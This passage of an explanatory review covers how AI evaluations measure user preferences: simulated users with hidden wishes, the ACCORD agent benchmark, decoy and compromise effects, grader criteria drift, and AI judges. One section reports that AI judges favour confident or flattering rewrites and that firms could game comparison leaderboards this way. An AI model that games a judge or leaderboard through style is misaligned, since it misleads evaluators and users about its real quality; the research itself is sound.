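4. She becomes aware of the next wish down when the system asks about it specifically or shows her something that satisfies it. Near misses also count a little, so a story about a dog may bring her closer to realising that she wants a cat.
5. The system earns one point for each wish she discovers, and loses up to one point for a long-winded reply.

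The trained models learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one of them. In creative writing, the best trained version of one small model brought out 45% of the wishes that at least one system found and at least one missed. The same model, untrained but instructed to help users discover what they wanted, brought out 39%. Training made no difference for a different small model on technical writing.

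Models that mostly asked clarifying questions did badly, partly because the simulated users can't answer an open question about a wish they haven't yet discovered. Real people might think for a moment and come up with something.

Seventy-five real people also tried the method, each writing a story, poem or essay with one of three systems. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model with instructions. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, the trained model's lead over the ordinary one was a single person. The trained model's users also tended to finish sooner, and one said it "anticipated what I was thinking", but others found its options overwhelming.

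Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes users already have a wish for the system to discover. For example, a simulated user who wants a cat in the story wants it before the conversation starts, and the system can't persuade her to want a parrot instead. They checked the 75 real conversations and found a clear change of mind in only four. This supports their assumption that people narrow down their wishes without backtracking, but a user who accepts the first suggestion she sees would also show no change of mind.

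### Scoring an agent on wishes that form late

Ordinary benchmarks state the task in full at the start, so they can't test how well an agent copes with missing wishes. *ACCORD* (2026) contains 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks in which a simulated user, played by GPT-5.1, reveals her wishes according to fixed rules:

- She states a firm wish, such as a shoe size, only if the agent asks about it.
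- She treats some wishes as flexible, and admits this only when the agent reports difficulty. Missing one of them costs part of a mark.
- She starts with some wishes that nothing on sale can meet, and accepts a particular substitute once the agent tells her so.
- She forms some wishes only when the agent mentions the very feature in question. A general question doesn't count.

In one task, the user wants protein powder that is dairy-free, gluten-free and preferably not genetically modified, for up to $45. She asks for strawberry but will settle for vanilla. She also wants a pack of 19 servings, but will say so only if the agent mentions that size. Suppose strawberry is unavailable and the agent buys a vanilla powder that is within budget and free of dairy and gluten, but is genetically modified and the wrong size. The agent gets full marks for four wishes, 0.4 for the flexible one and nothing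 for the size, a total of 4.4 out of 6, or 0.73.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, did best of the five systems tested. Even so, it met every wish in only 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. Its average scores for each kind of wish, in the tasks it completed, were:

| Kind of wish | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
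| Impossible, with a substitute | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed when the agent mentions a feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The high scores for flexible wishes are partly automatic, since an agent gets some credit for failing. No system scored above 0.30 in shopping on wishes that form late. The researchers also had each agent state, before every step, whether it was still unsure about anything the user wanted. This barely helped the stronger systems, and the weakest one used up its turns asking questions and often failed to finish. Newer systems may well do better.

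### Asking, or guessing the script

These scores depend on how closely a scripted user resembles a real one, and on whether an agent has to ask her anything to do well. An agent gets credit for any wish its purchase satisfies, even one it never learned about. With ordinary prompting, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, yet it scored 0.71 on her firm but unmentioned wishes, not far below Claude's 0.80. Some of those wishes must be easy to infer from the request or common among the products, so the score reflects sensible guessing as well as asking. That may not matter to a shopper who gets the right shoes, but it matters a great deal to anyone measuring how well an agent asks.

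Asking good questions isn't enough for an agent to succeed on wishes that form late, because the script requires the agent to name the exact feature. For the shopping tasks, the researchers deliberately chose unusual product options that people would be unlikely to want unprompted, and the simulated shop has more than a million products. An agent that asked "Does the size of the pack matter?" would learn nothing, although a real customer would probably say that it did. The travel tasks offer only about 14 options for each booking, so an agent can mention more of them, and every system scored higher on late-forming wishes in those tasks. This is consistent with the shopping score depending heavily on luck, though the researchers also wrote the travel wishes differently.

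The simulated user didn't always follow the script either. In the researchers' checks, when an agent named the right feature, it revealed the wish in only 78% of shopping cases and 75% of travel cases, so even an agent that always named the right feature would often fail to get the wish revealed.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) avoids that problem by giving its simulated user complete knowledge of the goal. It sets language models planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which the models know only some of what the user wants. None of the models asked a question first when simply told to name the user's goals, but telling them to ask greatly improved accuracy on some types of puzzle. The experiment cleanly tests whether a system can find out something the user already knows, but it doesn't cover users who don't know what they want.

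A scripted test is therefore a reasonable way to measure how well an agent uncovers wishes that users know they have but haven't stated, because the script can stand in for the user's memory. The results would be easier to interpret if testers also ran each agent without letting it contact the user, and reported how much the conversation added. Vague and late-forming wishes are harder to test, because the script's writers have to decide in advance what the user will turn out to want. An agent could also score well by proposing one feature after another until something matched the script. A real customer might find this tiresome, or might end up with extras, such as checked luggage and a rental car, that she hadn't wanted until the agent suggested them.

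## Whether seeing several answers reveals a preference or creates one

An agent that mentions a rental car may remind a traveller of something she needs or talk her into something she doesn't. Comparing answers side by side raises the same doubt. A voter on Arena who prefers the second of two answers may have recognised what she already wanted, or she may have formed the preference only because she saw the other answer beside it.

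Seeing more than one answer can affect a reader in three ways:

- She learns what is possible. If one of two holiday plans includes something to do when it rains, she may realise for the first time that she could ask for that.
- She notices features that are hard to judge alone. She may not know whether a plan with two hours of driving a day is a tiring one until she sees a plan with 40 minutes.
- The other answers sway her. A plan may appeal to her more because she has also seen a third plan that she would never choose.

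A reader who compares several answers may learn or notice things that leave her better informed, which is a reason to measure preferences this way. The drawback is that the comparison may also sway her, so that she would have chosen differently if the operator had happened to show her other answers.

### Two dictionaries

Before the casino study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal between choosing and pricing in students, and reported it in 1971. In their first experiment, 73% of the students set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. But the students chose between bets in pairs and priced them one at a time, so both the kind of response they gave and the number of bets they could see changed.

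In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee tested whether seeing options together changes how people value them. He asked everyone how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, but showed some people two dictionaries and others only one.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| People who saw one | $24 | $20 |

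Hsee's explanation is that few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, while anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries affected the price only when people could compare it with another number.

AI answers have features like this too. Suppose a landlord asks which expenses he can deduct from his tax. One answer lists eight in a tidy table and another lists fifteen in a clumsy paragraph. If he sees only the table, he can't tell that seven expenses are missing.

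Comparison probably gives the better measure in cases like these. Someone who owns the dictionary for ten years will miss the absent entries more than she minds the cover, and the landlord will lose money on the expenses he doesn't claim. But comparison also draws attention to differences that don't matter in use. If two answers differ only in how warmly they begin, a voter may choose between them for that reason, though neither opening would have bothered her on its own. People mostly use chatbots one answer at a time, so a leaderboard built from comparisons may partly rank systems by differences that users would never notice.

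### Scores against choices

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two methods agree for AI answers. They used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen paid workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three workers' judgments on each item and treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

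The two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI judge, but its tables show these figures the other way round.) That sounds like a very high rate of contradiction, but most of it involves ties:

| Scores and choices compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favoured the same answer | 27% |
| Both gave a tie | 13% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
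| They favoured opposite answers | 14% |

Only the last row contains outright reversals. Someone who scores two answers 5 out of 7 and then slightly prefers one of them hasn't contradicted herself, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record slight preferences.

Even the 14% includes ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers did the scoring and the choosing. To measure how much disagreement to expect, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority view of three others who had used the same method, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Comparing scores with choices under the same rule gives 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2). By this measure, workers using different methods disagreed no more than workers using the same method.

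The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a verdict pooled from three people should be steadier than one person's. The method may therefore have had some effect that this calculation doesn't show. All the answers also came from the same small model, and many pairs were probably close in quality. Still, the 59% is poor evidence that comparing answers changes what people want.

An appendix to the paper describes a test closer to Hsee's. Annotators scored both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at them side by side, so the scale stayed the same and only the number of answers in view changed. These scores disagreed with the scores given to each answer on its own for 58% of pairs. The appendix doesn't distinguish reversals from ties or specify whether people or an AI model gave the scores.

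No clear pattern explains why people judged answers differently when they compared them than when they scored them separately. In one case, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the denser one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite, with people scoring dense answers higher but favouring accuracy when they compared. Length doesn't explain the choices either, since preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

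The choice of method could still affect a leaderboard. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca. For each prompt, each version wrote 64 answers and submitted the one its automatic scorer rated highest. One scorer was trained on comparisons and the other on separate scores. People then judged both versions, and the ordinary Alpaca, against an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts.

| Version | Gain in win rate when people compared | Gain when people scored separately |
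|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scorer trained on separate scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

A leaderboard based on comparisons would put the first version clearly ahead, while one based on scores would show the two roughly tied. With 553 prompts, each win rate could be off by about four percentage points in either direction, so chance may explain part of the difference.

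The methods agree more often when one answer is much better than the other. In Bansal and colleagues' data, score gaps were largest for the pairs where both methods gave the same winner. In *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), 84 people rated chatbot answers one at a time. They gave higher ratings to answers from models that had been told what kind of reply the user was hinting at. The researchers then picked ten pairs with large rating gaps and showed them side by side to 29 new people, who also tended to choose the answers written with the hint. Results are less reliable when the answers are close in quality, which may partly explain why people's ratings and rankings in PRISM-X often produced different favourites.

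### Finding out what to ask for

The best evidence that people learn from seeing alternatives comes from writing tools. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model write 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and gives the user a labelled slider for each. For an urgent message about a software crash, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness.

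Sixteen people tried the sliders on five pieces of writing. Before they saw the sliders, they wrote down what they meant to change. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in words. One participant, who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, found a slider labelled "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

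That participant wanted something but lacked the word for it. For others, the slider may have suggested the wish. People given a control called "Vividness" and told to rely on the sliders may decide that their text could be more vivid. Mallavarapu and Gu could have tested for this by giving some people sliders unrelated to how the drafts varied. If those people had also said that the sliders were just what they wanted, enthusiasm for the real sliders would be weak evidence that they matched wishes people already had.

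The finished texts don't show whether seeing several answers reveals a preference or creates one. People found the sliders much less effort than typing instructions, but they rated their success the same with both, a median of 6 out of 7. They were also asked how well the text matched what they had in mind, but that is a poor test of a tool meant to offer things they hadn't thought of.

It is easier to tell whether seeing alternatives helps when a question has a right answer. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages in reply to a factual question. People who read more than one passage could notice inconsistencies, a sign of possible errors that readers of a single passage lacked. These inconsistencies lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their understanding of the information, most clearly for those who read two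 passages.

More answers can also mislead, particularly if they agree. Three answers from the same model may repeat the same mistake, and a reader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies this kind of pressure to conform, using panels of AI advisers and questions about income, reoffending and dating with checkable answers. In one comparison, giving a panel of three advisers photographs, names and a conversational style made no clear difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. However, only about 30 people per task saw this version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

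### Standards that change during grading

Reading answers can also change the standards people judge by. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people who build software with language models use a tool for writing automatic checks. Participants usually checked a model's work on 100 tweets, from which it had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, and describe each in a sentence. They marked outputs as good or bad while the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

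The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Five of them changed their criteria along the way, in two ways.

Participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. This is a form of learning, since nobody can list every mistake in advance. One participant, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

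Participants also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another had to work out whether a ban on hashtags also ruled out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

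It is harder to say whether this second change was learning. The two participants may have realised that their original rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered their standard to what this model could manage. If they lowered their standard, someone who grades a weak system first will be more lenient with the next one, so the grading order will affect the results. Shankar and colleagues couldn't check this because all the outputs came from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

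Consistent grades aren't always sincere either. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. In a repeat test, those grades would have looked like a settled preference.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle even with more time. They compare graders to judges in court, who keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Their evidence can't show this, because participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and only three revised their criteria in a second round. The study had nine participants, all experienced developers, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is.

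### Drift or overfitting

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), recorded people's criteria before and after they saw AI answers. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three requests, such as one for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good reply. They then read three AI answers to each request and added to or revised their criteria.

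Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote criteria based on professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar. None of them wrote any about clarity or layout. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about clarity and 1.4 about layout.

Some of the later criteria corrected mistakes. When an answer about losing weight recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. She almost certainly disapproved of these diets already, and only learned from the answer that she needed to say so. Other criteria described what an answer had already done. After one answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. The criteria of the experts and the lay users became more alike, and so did those of five AI models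 that did the same exercise.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or overfitting, the machine learning term for when a model matches its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A dietitian who has overfitted would have criteria that suit these three answers but miss the faults in the next three. The study leaves the question open and couldn't have answered it, because the participants all read the same answers. Their criteria would have converged whether they had all learned the same lesson from those answers or had all been swayed in the same direction.

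Showing different answers to different people would help tell whether a preference was revealed or created. If people add a criterion whichever answers they read, it is probably general. If only the readers of one answer add it, it may be just a reaction to that answer, though it could still be a good idea that the others had no chance to see.

For now, Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then review the outputs carefully if there is money for it. Writing criteria first protects the experts' original standards. An evaluator who follows this advice should keep the criteria written before and after seeing outputs in separate lists and score systems with each. If both lists produce the same ranking, it doesn't matter whether the later criteria reflect what the experts learned from the outputs or how the outputs swayed them.

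### A third answer on the screen

Learning and sway are hard to tell apart when a new answer contains something useful. They are easier to separate when it contains nothing anyone should want. Suppose an employer asks about the rules on holiday pay, which have six exceptions, and can choose between two answers:

| Answer | Length | Exceptions covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 words | 3 |
| B | 250 words | 6 |
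| C (added later) | 400 words | 5 |

Suppose a site shows a user two answers, A and B. A is quicker to read and B is more complete, so either is a reasonable choice. The site then adds C, which is longer than B and covers less, so nobody has a reason to pick it over B. In experiments with other kinds of options, adding a decoy like C made people more likely to choose the one like B. This is called the decoy effect. B is both shorter and more complete than C, while A is shorter but covers less, so the comparison with C makes B look like the clear winner.

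The compromise effect is similar. In an example from *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017), people offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20 tend to choose the good one. If the seller replaces the $10 product with an outstanding one for $25, more people choose the excellent one. The $15 and $20 products were available both times, so a fixed ranking of the products can't explain the switch.

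Kleinberg and colleagues study an extreme case in which a person always picks the option in a certain position, such as the middle one of three. Suppose a teacher has five drafts of a speech, lasting one, two, three, four and five minutes, and always picks the one of middle length. A researcher shows her three drafts, removes the one she picks, adds a new one, and repeats this until no drafts are left to add. She never picks the one-minute or five-minute draft, because neither can be in the middle.

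The researcher can now make her appear to have a firm, consistent preference for either shorter or longer drafts by changing which third draft is on the screen. If the one-minute draft is always there with two others, she picks the shorter of those two every time. If the five-minute draft is there instead, she picks the longer.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such a person's choices are about as easy to learn as those of someone with an ordinary ranking. In both cases, the number of questions needed for n options grows in proportion to n log n. So people swayed by the other options may still be predictable, but correctly predicting what the teacher will pick isn't evidence that she likes speeches of that length.

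Arena and compar:IA show two answers at a time, which rules out a decoy on the same screen, though answers from earlier votes might still have some influence. Sites and studies that show more than two, as PRISM did, could include a decoy. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds of a user preferring A to B don't depend on which other answers are shown. A decoy would violate that assumption, so an operator who switched from two answers to four to collect more data from each visit might also change the ranking.

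### Results from AI judges

Much of the recent evidence on choice-set effects in AI evaluation comes from AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then A, B and a different third answer. Changing the third answer reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 17% of cases. Reversals were more common with the smaller model, and with both models when the third answer came first in the list. Some reversals may be unrelated to the third answer's content, since almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's output.

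Tripathi and colleagues also tested how easily style sways an AI judge. They took answers that the judge had rejected and had another model rewrite them in a more confident, wordier or more flattering style without changing the facts. When the judge compared answers in pairs, it switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When it scored each answer separately, the rewriting changed the result only 9% of the time.

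Separate scoring may be too coarse to register small differences. When answers were of equal quality, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Separate scoring still caught answers that broke the user's instructions, even when they sounded confident, while direct comparison often missed them if they broke only one or two of the three instructions. These judges therefore picked up more differences when they saw two answers together, but many of those differences were irrelevant.

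A company could exploit rankings based on comparisons by making its system's answers sound more assertive. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked systems in this way, those systems climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved much less in one based on scores.

None of these experiments involved people. PRISM-X showed that people also like longer and more flattering answers, but they might not switch 35% of the time, or be affected by a third answer as often as a Llama model is. Operators who use AI judges can take the figures as a direct warning, but those who rely on human votes would need to run a similar test on voters.

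### How to tell learning from sway

None of the studies above combines the steps needed to separate learning from sway in people's preferences between AI answers. An experiment with people planning a weekend away could do it:

1. Each person writes down what she wants from a travel plan.
2. The researchers assign people to groups at random. The one-plan group reads an AI plan with nothing for bad weather. The two-plan group sees the same plan next to a longer one with a rainy-day alternative, and picks one. The decoy group picks from those two and a third plan, which is longer still and has a poorer rainy-day alternative.
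3. Two weeks later, everybody chooses between two new plans for a different town. One has a rainy-day alternative and there is no decoy.
4. Everyone then receives one plan to use on a real trip. Half of each group, chosen at random, get a plan with a rainy-day alternative. After the trip, they rate how well the plan served them.

Learning and sway should produce different results:

| Measurement | If people learned something useful | If the other plans swayed them |
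|---|---|---|
| First choice | The decoy makes no difference | The decoy group picks the rainy-day plan more often than the two-plan group |
| Choice two weeks later | Both groups that saw a rainy-day plan want one more often than the one-plan group | All three groups choose alike |
| Rating after the trip | People who chose a rainy-day plan at two weeks are more satisfied if they get one | Getting one makes no difference to them |

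Step 3 uses new plans because people who see the same answers again may remember what they chose. The three-day test described earlier reused the same pairs, so it couldn't show whether a preference carries over to other answers.

The delayed choice can't show by itself whether seeing several answers revealed a preference or created one, because people can forget a useful lesson and the effect of being swayed can last. Someone who picked the rainy-day plan because of the decoy may come to see herself as a person who plans for rain, and choose accordingly for years. The experiment therefore has to follow people until they have used a plan.

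Random assignment in step 4 is necessary because choosing something can make people happier with it. If the travellers received the plans they had picked, their ratings would mix the value of the plan with the pleasure of getting what they chose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but that it shifted preferences even among those who hadn't. In its two studies with live conversations, the researchers assigned people to talk to either a human or an AI, and the final analysis included 944 people.

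A fourth group could test whether being told about a rainy-day alternative has the same effect as seeing one. These people would read one plan and a sentence explaining that some plans include such an alternative. If they came to want one as often as the two-plan group did, the information alone was enough, and a questionnaire could replace the comparison. If they didn't, people probably need to see the two plans together to judge what the alternative is worth.

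If seeing both plans raised the share of people who later choose the rainy-day one from 50% to 60%, the experiment would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 in four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The satisfaction test would need more, because it compares people within each group and because a rainy-day plan is little use in good weather. HUMAINE was far larger, so recruiting that many people is feasible. A voting site could run the first three steps more cheaply by showing some visitors one answer and others two or three, if it could recognise them when they returned.
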